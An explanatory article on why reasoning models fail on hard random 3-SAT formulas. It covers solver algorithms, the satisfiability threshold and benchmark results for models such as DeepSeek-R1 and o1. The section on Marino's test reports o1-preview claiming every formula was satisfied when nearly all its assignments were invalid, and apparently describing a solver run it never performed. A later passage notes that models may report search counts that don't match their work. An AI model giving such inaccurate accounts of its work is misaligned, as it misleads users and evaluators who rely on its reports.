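# Why Reasoning Models Fail on Hard Satisfiability Problems

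## Satisfiability problems, hard instances and reasoning models

The Boolean satisfiability problem is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Questions about schedules, plans and electronic circuits translate readily into this form, and computer scientists have been writing programs to solve them, called solvers, since the early 1960s. In the last few years, the problem has also become a test for language models, especially reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models handle small formulas far better than general-purpose models do, but their success rates drop steeply once the formulas get hard enough, and researchers disagree about why. They have a better understanding of what makes a formula hard, from research on solvers that mostly predates language models. Two formulas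 of the same size can differ enormously in how much search they require.

### Formulas, witnesses and NP-completeness

A literal is a variable or its negation: x, or ¬x (read "not x"), which is true exactly when x is false. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, so it holds when at least one of its literals is true. A formula in the standard form is a list of clauses that must all hold at once. If every clause has three literals, the problem goes by the name 3-SAT. Here is a case with three variables and four clauses:

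(x ∨ y ∨ z), (¬x ∨ y ∨ z), (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Three of the four clauses contain z without negation, so setting z to true satisfies them. The remaining clause, (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z), then needs x or y to be false. Setting x to false satisfies it, whatever the value of y. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the assignment x = false, y = true, z = true is a witness. Anyone can check it by finding a true literal in each clause.

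A three-literal clause is false under exactly one of the eight assignments to its variables. For example, (x ∨ y ∨ z) is false only when x, y and z are all false. The four clauses above therefore rule out four of the eight assignments. Adding clauses with the other four patterns of negation would rule out the rest and make the formula unsatisfiable.

Checking a witness stays quick as formulas grow. For a formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses, it means reading 213 short clauses, while trying every assignment means testing 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. An unsatisfiable formula has no comparable witness, because no single assignment can show that all the others fail.

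Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be translated into it without growing much. 3-SAT is also NP-complete. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method that was fast on every formula would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026 according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Most researchers expect that there is no such method.

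The best worst-case bound improved in October 2026. Algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)), which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that the exponent has to grow in proportion to n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the exponent is only slightly smaller than before and the bound is still far from polynomial. The improvement also has no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method but still estimated that it becomes faster than the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT only when the number of variables reaches about 2 to the power 8.6 billion.

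The NP-completeness of satisfiability concerns the worst case and does not by itself imply that a given formula will be hard. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

The decision version of the problem asks only whether a formula is satisfiable; the search version also asks for a satisfying assignment when there is one. The difference is small for a reliable solver, because a program that can decide satisfiability can also find an assignment. It sets x to true, checks whether the rest is still satisfiable, switches x to false if not, and goes on to the next variable. The difference matters more for a language model, which can get a one-word answer right by luck. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on both versions in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, presenting the formulas either as lists of integers or as a puzzle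 about a restaurant order, in which each diner is a clause and each dish a variable.

### Backtracking search

The classic method for solving a formula is the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm of 1962, usually shortened to DPLL. It builds an assignment one variable at a time and retreats when the assignment cannot work. Six clauses over the variables a, b, c and d are enough to show it:

- C1: (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)
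- C2: (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
- C3: (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)
- C4: (¬a ∨ b ∨ c)
- C5: (b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)
- C6: (a ∨ b ∨ d)

The solver starts with a choice, say a = true. No clause forces a value yet, so it makes another choice, b = true. Now two of the three literals in C1 are false, so c must be true. Setting a forced value like this is called propagation, and one forced value often forces another. With a and c true, C2 requires d to be true, but with b and c true, C3 requires d to be false. Since d cannot be both, the solver has reached a conflict.

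The solver backtracks to its latest choice and reverses it, so a stays true and b becomes false. C4 now forces c to be true, C2 again requires d to be true, and C5 requires d to be false, which is a second conflict. Both values of b have now failed, so a cannot be true. The solver goes back further and sets a = false, which satisfies C1, C2 and C4. Choosing b = true satisfies C5 and C6, choosing c = true forces d to be false through C3, and every clause holds.

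The search met two conflicts before finding a solution, whereas checking assignments one by one could have taken up to sixteen tries. Researchers often measure a formula's difficulty by the number of conflicts, because it counts how often a systematic search had to undo assignments. If the formula had been unsatisfiable, the solver would have had to continue until every branch ended in a conflict.

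Modern solvers add clause learning, in a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After a conflict, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. The first conflict above depended only on a and b both being true, so the solver may add (¬a ∨ ¬b). Combining this clause with the second conflict yields the one-literal clause ¬a, which means that a is false in every satisfying assignment.

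The solver learns ¬a too late to save any work in a formula this small. But if there were twenty more variables, all set before a, plain backtracking could run into the same two conflicts under each combination of their values, up to about a million times, whereas a solver that records ¬a would run into them only once.

### Random formulas and the threshold

Researchers mostly generate formulas at random, because this gives them many formulas whose difficulty they can control. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three different variables chosen uniformly at random, and each variable is negated with probability 1/2. The main control is the clause density α, which is the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n. For example, a formula with 20 variables and 60 clauses has density 3.

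Each added clause can only remove satisfying assignments, so formulas tend to be satisfiable at low densities and unsatisfiable at high ones. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a random formula has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments. When the density exceeds about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nearly all large formulas must be unsatisfiable. The transition actually occurs at a lower density, because a minority of formulas with very many satisfying assignments keeps the average up while most formulas already have none.

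For large formulas, the change happens at a density of about 4.267, called the satisfiability threshold. Almost all large random formulas are satisfiable just below this density, and almost none are just above it. Statistical physicists first predicted this figure, and for a long time nobody could prove even that a fixed threshold exists. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts how Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved this in 2026 for every clause length of three or more. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, then proved that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26679. The proven lower bound is much weaker, at 3.52, according to Vorobyev (2026) in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold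 for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, notes that it is still an open problem whether the physicists' value is exactly right for 3-SAT. This uncertainty hardly matters for experiments, because counting the satisfiable formulas in a large sample shows directly where the change happens.

Gamarnik's exposition of the OpenAI proof also illustrates how a formula stops being satisfiable as clauses are added one by one. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment, as variable a does in the six-clause example. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen, each at the value that makes its literal false. With f frozen variables out of n, the chance of that is (f/(2n))³, which is negligible while few variables are frozen and one in 64 when half are.

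### Why the hardest formulas lie in the middle

Unlike the share of satisfiable formulas, a solver's effort is low at small densities, peaks near the threshold, and falls again beyond it. Hazra and colleagues plotted this for MiniSAT, a widely used solver, and found that its average running time was longest at densities close to 4.267.

At low density, solutions are nearly everywhere. With 50 variables and 100 clauses, the average formula has about 1.8 billion satisfying assignments, so most early choices are harmless and the solver seldom has to undo one. At high density, solutions are scarce, but the search is still short. With 400 clauses on 50 variables, each variable appears in about 24 clauses, so a few choices force the values of many others and lead to a conflict while most variables are still unset. The solver can then rule out a huge block of assignments after checking very little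 of it.

Near the threshold, solutions are few or absent, so the solver is likely to make a wrong early choice that it has to undo. The clauses are also too sparse to expose the mistake at once. The solver sets many more variables before it reaches a contradiction, then backtracks repeatedly, and may have to search most of a large tree before it can reverse the early choice. Computer scientists call the whole curve the easy-hard-easy pattern and the densities around the peak the hard region.

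"Easy" and "hard" are relative terms here. At a fixed density above the threshold, the search still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but more slowly than at the peak. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, which a computer can check instantly at any density. When a language model fails on a ten-variable formula from the hard region, that formula is hard only compared with others of its size, and the difference is negligible for a solver.

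A further difficulty is that the threshold is not sharp for small formulas. Vorobyev describes sharpness by the densities at which the probability of satisfiability drops below 90% and below 10%. These densities become arbitrarily close as the number of variables grows, but they are far apart when there are few variables.

The extreme case, a formula with only three variables, can be worked out exactly. Every clause contains all three variables, so clauses differ only in which variables are negated. There are eight possible patterns of negation, and the formula is satisfiable unless it contains all eight. If clauses may repeat, the share of formulas that are satisfiable is 91% at 12 clauses (density 4), 86% at 13 clauses (the supposed threshold), 50% between 19 and 20 clauses (density about 6.5), and less than 10% at 33 clauses (density 11).

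The transition sharpens quickly as formulas get larger. K-Dense's *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, a company report on a solver written from scratch, finds that half the formulas are satisfiable at density 4.37 for 50 variables and 4.27 for 100. It used 1,120 formulas across two sizes and 16 densities, or 35 per combination if they were divided evenly, so the second decimal is not very reliable, but the decrease with size fits the theory.

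Tests on language models often use very small formulas. Hazra and colleagues generated formulas with one to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. They defined the hard region as the range of densities where some random formulas are satisfiable and others are not. For formulas this small, the region is wide, and a formula's density is only a loose guide to how much search it needs.

### Two literals instead of three

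The threshold alone does not make formulas hard. 2-SAT, in which every clause has two literals, also has a threshold, at density 1, which Chvátal and Reed proved in 1992 in the paper where they also proposed the general conjecture. Yet solvers can handle any 2-SAT formula, at the threshold or away from it, in time proportional to its length.

The reason is that each two-literal clause is equivalent to a pair of implications. The clause (a ∨ b), for example, means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. The whole formula is therefore a network of implications. Take (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c). If b is true, c must be true by the third clause and false by the fourth. If b is false, a must be true by the first clause and false by the second. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. In general, a 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when a chain of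 implications leads from some variable to its negation and another leads back. An algorithm can check for such loops in a single pass through the network.

When one literal in a three-literal clause is false, at least one of the other two must be true, and the solver has to choose which to try. These choices make the search tree branch. In a two-literal clause, one false literal forces the other to be true, so 2-SAT does not require a long search. The need for a long search therefore cannot explain a dip in a model's accuracy near the 2-SAT threshold, which makes 2-SAT a useful control for the experiments on 3-SAT.

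### General-purpose and reasoning models

The best-known experiments compare two kinds of language model. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), answer directly or after a short explanation. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), first write a chain of thought that can run to many thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The token budget caps the length of this chain of thought, which limits how much search a model can write down.

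The difference comes from training, which *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail for R1. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on large amounts of text, and first used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental version, R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. An automatic check rewarded only correct final answers and the required format, not the steps in between. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

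During training, the model's chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself had a longer training process. DeepSeek first trained it on several thousand worked examples, then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, with further training on selected answers between them. In the first round, DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens.

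R1 and V3 were built from the same base model, so a gap between them on satisfiability problems suggests an effect of later training. Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret. Hazra and colleagues preferred R1 to other reasoning models because they could inspect its chain of thought, whereas the leading alternatives hid theirs or showed it only on a website. In R1's text they found passages that resemble a tree search with backtracking, much like the search on a, b, c and d above. They found nothing comparable in the output of the general-purpose models.

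Stronger models have since replaced all four, and by the autumn of 2026 their successors were contributing to the theory of satisfiability. An internal OpenAI model produced the company's proof that the threshold exists, Majdoddin developed his proofs with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Panchenko credits ChatGPT Astra with the argument that prompted his survey. Proving a general theorem about formulas is a different task from searching through a single formula without error, so these results do not establish how a current model would score on the older tests. However, the R1 and o1-mini scores come from models that are now about two years old.

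## Success rates as clause density approaches the threshold

If language models solved formulas the way solvers do, the same formulas should be hard for both. Researchers can test this by keeping the formulas small and varying the clause density. A success rate that drops near the threshold and rises again beyond it would match the easy-hard-easy pattern of solvers. If the rate stays low beyond the threshold, that would suggest the models have some other difficulty with dense formulas.

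### GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on GPT-4 Turbo and five other general-purpose models. They generated 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables, about two-thirds of them satisfiable, and tested the models on roughly 6,000. In the search version, GPT-4 Turbo did reasonably well at low and high densities but was only about 10% accurate in the hard region. It did slightly better on the decision version.

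GPT-4 Turbo was also the only one of the six models whose success rate recovered at high densities. The rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8×7B fell and stayed low, which Hazra and colleagues call an easy-hard-hard pattern. GPT-4 Turbo probably recovered because nearly all formulas far beyond the threshold are unsatisfiable, and it was better than the others at recognising unsatisfiable formulas. A model's success rate cannot recover if it keeps proposing assignments for these formulas, even if they require little search.

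Adding three worked examples to the prompt improved GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at densities below the hard region and reduced it at densities above. Accuracy stayed low within the hard region. The model reached almost 100% when it only had to translate the puzzles for a solver, so its failures did not come from misreading them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and four general-purpose models

Hazra and colleagues presented a follow-up at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 that used newer models and much the same design. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on about 5,000 random formulas, the largest of which had 10 variables and 110 clauses. The formulas in the pool they drew from averaged 7.2 variables and 33 clauses.

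In the restaurant version, a diner who likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli stands for the clause (pie ∨ ¬burger ∨ ¬ravioli). The diner is content if the group orders pie, leaves out burgers, or leaves out ravioli. The model must list the dishes to order and the dishes to avoid so that every diner is content, or leave both lists empty if that is impossible. In the integer version, the model returns a truth value for each variable, or an empty answer if the formula is unsatisfiable. The researchers checked the answers with MiniSAT.

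In the search version, the success rates of all four general-purpose models fell to about 10% in the hard region and were much higher on either side of it. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, also scored about 10% in the hard region, so more than a year of progress in general-purpose models had made little difference there. Worked examples again did not help there.

R1's success rate also dropped in the hard region, but it was still higher there than the other models' rates in the easy regions. Hazra and colleagues show R1's rates only as curves and do not state the lowest rate in their text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model they tested, also outperformed the general-purpose models. Among the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger ones generally did better.

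The decision version produced a similar curve. R1 was good at recognising satisfiable formulas, but in the hard region it often failed to find a satisfying assignment. Its written search sometimes skipped a clause or stopped before trying every branch.

The token limits favoured R1, which could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, while the other models were limited to 8,000 to 16,000 tokens in total. This probably mattered little for the comparison, because the general-purpose models did not use all the tokens they were allowed. Their answers stayed roughly the same length as formulas got longer, whereas R1 wrote more.

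### Putting numbers on the gap

A similar experiment at Microsoft Research supplies figures for R1. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested nine models on the search version of 3-SAT, using formulas with 4 to 15 variables. For each size, they generated 20 formulas in each of four settings:

- half the threshold density (about 2.13), where solutions are plentiful;
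- the threshold density (about 4.26);
- the threshold density again, but only formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment;
- double the threshold density (about 8.52), where almost all formulas are unsatisfiable.

On average across all four settings and five runs, o3-mini solved 96.1% of the problems, o1 88.9% and R1 81.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, solved 12.9%. The reasoning models did better than the general-purpose models in every setting.

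The overall scores also limit the possible scores at the threshold, because half the formulas were at that density. R1 scored 81.3% overall, so it must have solved at least 62.6% of the threshold formulas, even if it solved all the others. The same calculation gives a minimum of 77.8% for o1 and 92.2% for o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have solved at most 25.8%, and only if it failed on all the others. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10% that Hazra and colleagues found, because the formulas differ in size and a quarter of them have a single solution. But they confirm a very large gap between the two kinds of model, and they show that R1's lowest success rate was well above zero for formulas this small.

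Scores also depend partly on luck from one run to the next. Most models gained 10 to 15 percentage points when Balachandran and colleagues counted a formula as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, and scores dropped by a similar amount when all five had to succeed. A model that fails on a small formula in one attempt therefore often solves it in another.

### 2-SAT and Horn formulas

Hazra and colleagues repeated their test on 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, two kinds of formula that never need a long search. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a negation, so a clause such as (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) works as the rule "if a and b are true, c is true". One can solve a Horn formula without guessing or backtracking by starting with every variable false and setting a variable to true only when a rule or a one-literal clause requires it. If this leads to a contradiction, the formula is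 unsatisfiable.

R1 was almost perfect on both 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, and its success rate did not drop near the 2-SAT threshold at clause density 1. The general-purpose models' success rates did drop near that threshold, and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT.

The high scores need careful interpretation because only about 16% of the formulas in each of these two collections were satisfiable. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored about 84% overall. But it would have failed at low densities, where most 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable, so it could not have produced R1's flat curve.

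The general-purpose models' scores also dipped on 2-SAT at density 1, and the difficulty of search cannot explain that dip because 2-SAT needs no long search. Near both the 2-SAT and 3-SAT thresholds, solutions become scarce, and it becomes harder to guess from the density alone whether a formula has any. Either change could lower the score of a model that does little searching, so the general-purpose models' dip on 3-SAT is weak evidence that they fail because of the search required. R1's results fit the search explanation better, since its accuracy dropped on 3-SAT but not on the two problems that require no backtracking.

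### Marino's test of o1-preview

The poorest results for an early reasoning model come from *Fast Analysis of the OpenAI O1-Preview Model in Solving Random K-SAT Problem* (Marino, 2024), a small study carried out within a week of the model's release. For 3-SAT, Marino generated 100 formulas with ten variables each, ten formulas at each density from 3 to 4.8 in steps of 0.2. He asked o1-preview for a satisfying assignment to each, written as a string of zeros and ones. The model's output described all 100 formulas as satisfied, but only two of the assignments were valid.

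The model's success rate is barely distinguishable from guessing. A random assignment satisfies a 30-clause formula about 1.8% of the time and a 48-clause formula about 0.16% of the time. Across Marino's 100 formulas, random assignments would yield 0.7 valid solutions on average, and two or more about one time in six. Marino also counted how many clauses each assignment left unsatisfied. A random assignment leaves one clause in eight unsatisfied on average. The model's assignments left fewer than that at some densities and about as many at others, so they were sometimes better than random even when they were not solutions.

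o1-preview also did poorly on 2-SAT and 4-SAT. On 2-SAT, it worked well up to density 0.6, only six clauses on ten variables, and then began to return assignments that did not satisfy the formulas. On 4-SAT, it again found two valid assignments. From density 8.6, it also began replying that the formulas were too complex to solve by hand and recommending a solver. It did this for all ten formulas at density 9.4, where Marino stopped testing. In a later check with 20 variables, it found no solutions to 3-SAT formulas at densities of 3.8 or more.

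This result does not show that reasoning models were unable to solve ten-variable formulas in 2024. Marino submitted the formulas in batches of ten 2-SAT, five 3-SAT or two 4-SAT formulas per message because his accounts limited how many questions he could ask. He acknowledges that the model might have done better with one formula at a time. The full o1 model, released that December, solved 88.9% of the formulas in Balachandran and colleagues' test, which included larger formulas. Batching and the change of model could both have contributed to the difference, but no experiment separates their effects. Marino's prompt also asked for a satisfying assignment without offering "unsatisfiable" as an answer, although some formulas near the threshold have no solution.

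Marino's paper is also known for claiming that o1-preview called an outside solver. He based this on references to programs such as MiniSAT in the reasoning text that ChatGPT showed in a drop-down field, and supposed that the model then failed to copy the solver's answer correctly. The one log he reproduces is ambiguous because it contains references both to using a solver and to then "simulating the process". A solver would have returned a valid assignment for every satisfiable formula, so the nearly complete failure on 3-SAT suggests that the model wrote about running a solver without doing so, although the displayed text cannot settle the matter.

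### Why the curve is a trough

In the 2025 experiment by Hazra and colleagues, success rates fell as clause density approached the threshold and partly recovered beyond it. Formulas keep getting longer as density rises. With ten variables, they grow from 10 clauses at density 1 to 110 at density 11. If length were the main difficulty, success rates would have kept falling beyond the threshold.

Success rates are harder to interpret at clause densities past the trough than at densities before it, because an unsatisfiable formula has no assignment for the model to produce. In this experiment, an empty answer was correct for every unsatisfiable formula, whether the model had ruled out every assignment or had given up.

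Hazra and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a model was given a formula with 10 variables and 49 clauses. The model (a general-purpose one, since R1 attempted every problem) wrote that solving it by hand was unfeasible and ended with an empty answer. The test counts this answer as correct because the formula is unsatisfiable, even though the model gave up on solving it.

The proof uses only 11 of the 49 clauses. Suppose x₄ is true. The clauses (x₇ ∨ x₉ ∨ ¬x₄) and (x₇ ∨ ¬x₉ ∨ ¬x₄) then require x₇ to be true, whatever the value of x₉. With x₄ and x₇ both true, two more clauses require x₂ and x₁₀ to be true, but a fifth clause, (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₁₀), forbids x₂, x₄ and x₁₀ from all being true. So x₄ must be false. If x₃ is then true, x₈ and x₉ must also be true, but another clause forbids that combination when x₄ is false. If x₃ is false, x₁₀ must be false, and the remaining two clauses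 require x₁ to be both true and false. A search that branches on x₄ and then x₃ finishes after three contradictions. The model did not carry out any of these steps, but its mark would have been the same if it had.

Part of the recovery may also come from differences in formula size. Hazra and colleagues varied the density in finer steps for some sizes than for others, so the mix of sizes changes with density. Between densities 4 and 4.6, the formulas have 7.2 variables on average, and ten-variable formulas are the most common. From density 7 upwards, every size from three to ten is equally common and the average is 6.5. This small drop in average size makes the dense formulas slightly easier, apart from any effect of density itself.

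In other tests, accuracy did not recover beyond the threshold. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked three general-purpose models whether random formulas were satisfiable. The formulas with a density of about 3 were satisfiable, and those with a density of about 6 were not. Although the solver needed very little search for the dense formulas, accuracy fell from 92% to 27% for Llama 3.3, from 100% to 0% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 38% to 2% for Mistral Large 3, which often gave no verdict. Like most of the models of 2024, these three did badly on dense formulas because they rarely recognised unsatisfiable ones. Whether a general-purpose model's accuracy recovers beyond the threshold therefore seems to depend mainly on how readily it answers "unsatisfiable".

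Verma also points out that the decline in success as density approaches the threshold is ambiguous. In random formulas, density and the amount of search required rise together over this range, so a model that relied on density as a cue could show the same decline as a model whose searches were getting longer. Some benchmarks cover only this decline. *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, uses densities from 2.5 to 4.5, so it could not detect a recovery at higher densities.

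The reasoning models provide better evidence of a real trough because they identify unsatisfiable formulas far more often. However, the amount of text they write does not follow the pattern of a solver's effort, which falls again at high densities. R1 wrote more as density increased and still wrote a lot at high densities, apparently because it tried several approaches before concluding that a formula was unsatisfiable. Balachandran and colleagues also found that reasoning models used many tokens at double the threshold density.

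Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave models formulas with 75 variables at five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 and asked them to report how many branches they had explored. MiniSAT's branch count peaked near the threshold, while the models' reported counts mostly stayed low or fluctuated with no such peak. These counts are poor evidence about the search, since a model can report a number that doesn't match what it did, but they don't support the idea that the models were running a solver's algorithm.

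*SATURN* (2025), a paper on training models with satisfiability problems, argues more generally that the solver's pattern is barely visible when a model works by trial and verification. It proposes measuring difficulty by the length of the clauses and the numbers of variables and clauses. A linear fit on this measure explained about 71% and 72% of the variation in two models' success within three attempts. Density is therefore an incomplete guide to difficulty, although the density experiments did find a dip in success.

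### What ten-variable formulas can show

The table shows how many of the 1,024 possible assignments satisfy a random ten-variable 3-SAT formula on average, and how often a single random guess would succeed.

| Density | Clauses | Average number of satisfying assignments | Chance that a random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 | 26% |
| 2 | 20 | 71 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 1.8% |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 | 0.32% |
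| 6 | 60 | 0.34 | 0.03% |
| 11 | 110 | 0.0004 | 0.00004% |

At density 1, a guess is right about a quarter of the time, and a model that repairs a few unsatisfied clauses will often find a solution. Near the threshold, a guess is right about once in 300 tries. High scores at low density are therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to search, and any method that relies partly on luck should do somewhat worse towards the threshold. The general-purpose models did better on formulas with more solutions, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

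The searches are also very short. R1's limit of 32,000 tokens would allow about 31 tokens for each of the 1,024 assignments, and backtracking needs to consider far fewer. On the 49-clause formula, it reached three dead ends. Formulas of this size don't require an exponentially long search, so that cannot be why R1 fails on them. The tests measure how reliably a model carries out a short search with few solutions to find.

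Success rates on small formulas do not locate the threshold precisely. The transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas is gradual at these sizes, and mixing formulas with three to ten variables spreads it further because each size has a different midpoint. A dip "around 4.267" in such data therefore covers a broad range of densities, where satisfiable formulas have few solutions and many formulas have none.

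Small formulas had also become too easy for the best models by early 2025. On formulas of up to 15 variables, o3-mini scored 96.1%, which left little room for a drop in accuracy near the threshold. Showing such a drop in a stronger model would require larger formulas.

Raising the density eventually makes formulas easier again, so success rates can recover, but adding variables does not have this effect. Doubling a ten-variable formula at density 4.3 increases the clauses from 43 to 86 and the possible assignments from 1,024 to about a million. Doubling it again raises the possible assignments past a trillion. Size and density also interact. Balachandran and colleagues found that the reasoning models' accuracy dropped significantly above ten variables in the two settings at the threshold density.

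## Success rates as problems get larger

The models differ more clearly on larger problems than on the small formulas used in the density experiments. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras et al., 2025) used logic-grid puzzles and measured their size by the number of possible arrangements. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu et al., 2025) turned formulas into short stories and measured their size by the number of clauses. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) used plain 3-SAT formulas with up to 80 variables.

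The table gives success rates on all three, from the smallest problems to the largest. The reasoning models are o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the rest are general-purpose models.

| Problems | Model | Released | Problem sizes | Success rate at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | o1 | December 2024 | under 10³ / 10³–10⁶ / 10⁶–10¹⁰ / over 10¹⁰ arrangements | 97.2% / 92.1% / 78.0% / 42.5% |
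| Logic-grid puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | same | 98.4% / 95.7% / 73.5% / 28.5% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | o1-mini | September 2024 | same | 87.5% / 76.8% / 39.0% / 12.0% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | same | 84.7% / 28.9% / 4.0% / 1.0% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | GPT-4o | May 2024 | same | 80.0% / 19.6% / 2.5% / 0.5% |
| Story puzzles | o4-mini | April 2025 | 4–19 / 20–30 / 31–50 clauses | 97.6% / 92.6% / 78.0% |
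| Story puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | same | 96.5% / 88.6% / 77.5% |
| Story puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | same | 91.1% / 70.7% / 62.3% |
| Story puzzles | GPT-4o | May 2024 | same | 69.9% / 54.8% / 50.0% |
| 3-SAT formulas | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 20 / 40 / 60 / 80 variables, with as many clauses | 99% / 91% / 64% / 13% |
| 3-SAT formulas | o3-mini | January 2025 | same | 72% / 71% / 30% / 12% |
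| 3-SAT formulas | o1-mini | September 2024 | same | 92% / 20% / 0% / 0% |
| 3-SAT formulas | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | same | 62% / 19% / 8% / 2% |
| 3-SAT formulas | GPT-4o | May 2024 | same | 43% / 1% / 0% / 0% |

On the story puzzles, a model only has to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once, so guessing scores 50%. The other two tests require a full solution.

### Logic-grid puzzles

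A logic-grid puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, and the clues leave exactly one way to match everything up. One of the puzzles from Lin and colleagues has three houses. The occupants are Arnold, Eric and Peter, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
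- Eric is the one who likes milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he cannot be in the first house. The last clue rules out the second, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in the third. The cook is then in the second house, which leaves the third for the photographer and the first for the gardener. Arnold, who drinks water, must be in the second house, and Peter drinks tea in the first.

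A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, because the values of each attribute can go in N! orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1). Three houses and three attributes give 6³, or 216, arrangements. Six houses and six attributes give 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, roughly the number of assignments for a formula with 57 variables.

Lin and colleagues generated 40 puzzles for every grid size from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, 1,000 in all. For each puzzle they chose a solution at random, listed the clues that were true of it, and removed clues as long as a solver confirmed that there was still only one solution. A model had to fill in the whole grid correctly. Since every puzzle has exactly one solution, guessing it is practically impossible on the larger grids, and a model gains nothing by answering that no solution exists.

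Overall, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles, R1 78.7%, o1-mini 59.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models, 36.2%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of puzzle sizes, and 600 of the 1,000 puzzles have fewer than a million arrangements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed o1 by 12.5 percentage points on puzzles with fewer than 1,000 arrangements (about the number of assignments for a ten-variable formula) and by 74 points on puzzles with between a million and ten billion.

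The reasoning models still solved problems at sizes where the general-purpose models had almost completely failed, but their success rates also fell as the problems got larger. R1's success rate fell by 3 percentage points between the first two size classes, 22 at the next step and 45 at the last.

The decline also occurs over a smaller increase in grid size than the numbers of arrangements suggest. A 4 × 4 grid has about 330,000 arrangements and a 5 × 5 grid has about 25 billion, so adding one house and one attribute moves a puzzle up two classes.

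Making a general-purpose model bigger helped only with the smaller puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 0.7% of puzzles with between a thousand and a million possible arrangements, the 70-billion version solved 10.4%, and the 405-billion version solved 22.5%. No version solved more than 1.5% of the puzzles in the next size class, and none solved any in the largest.

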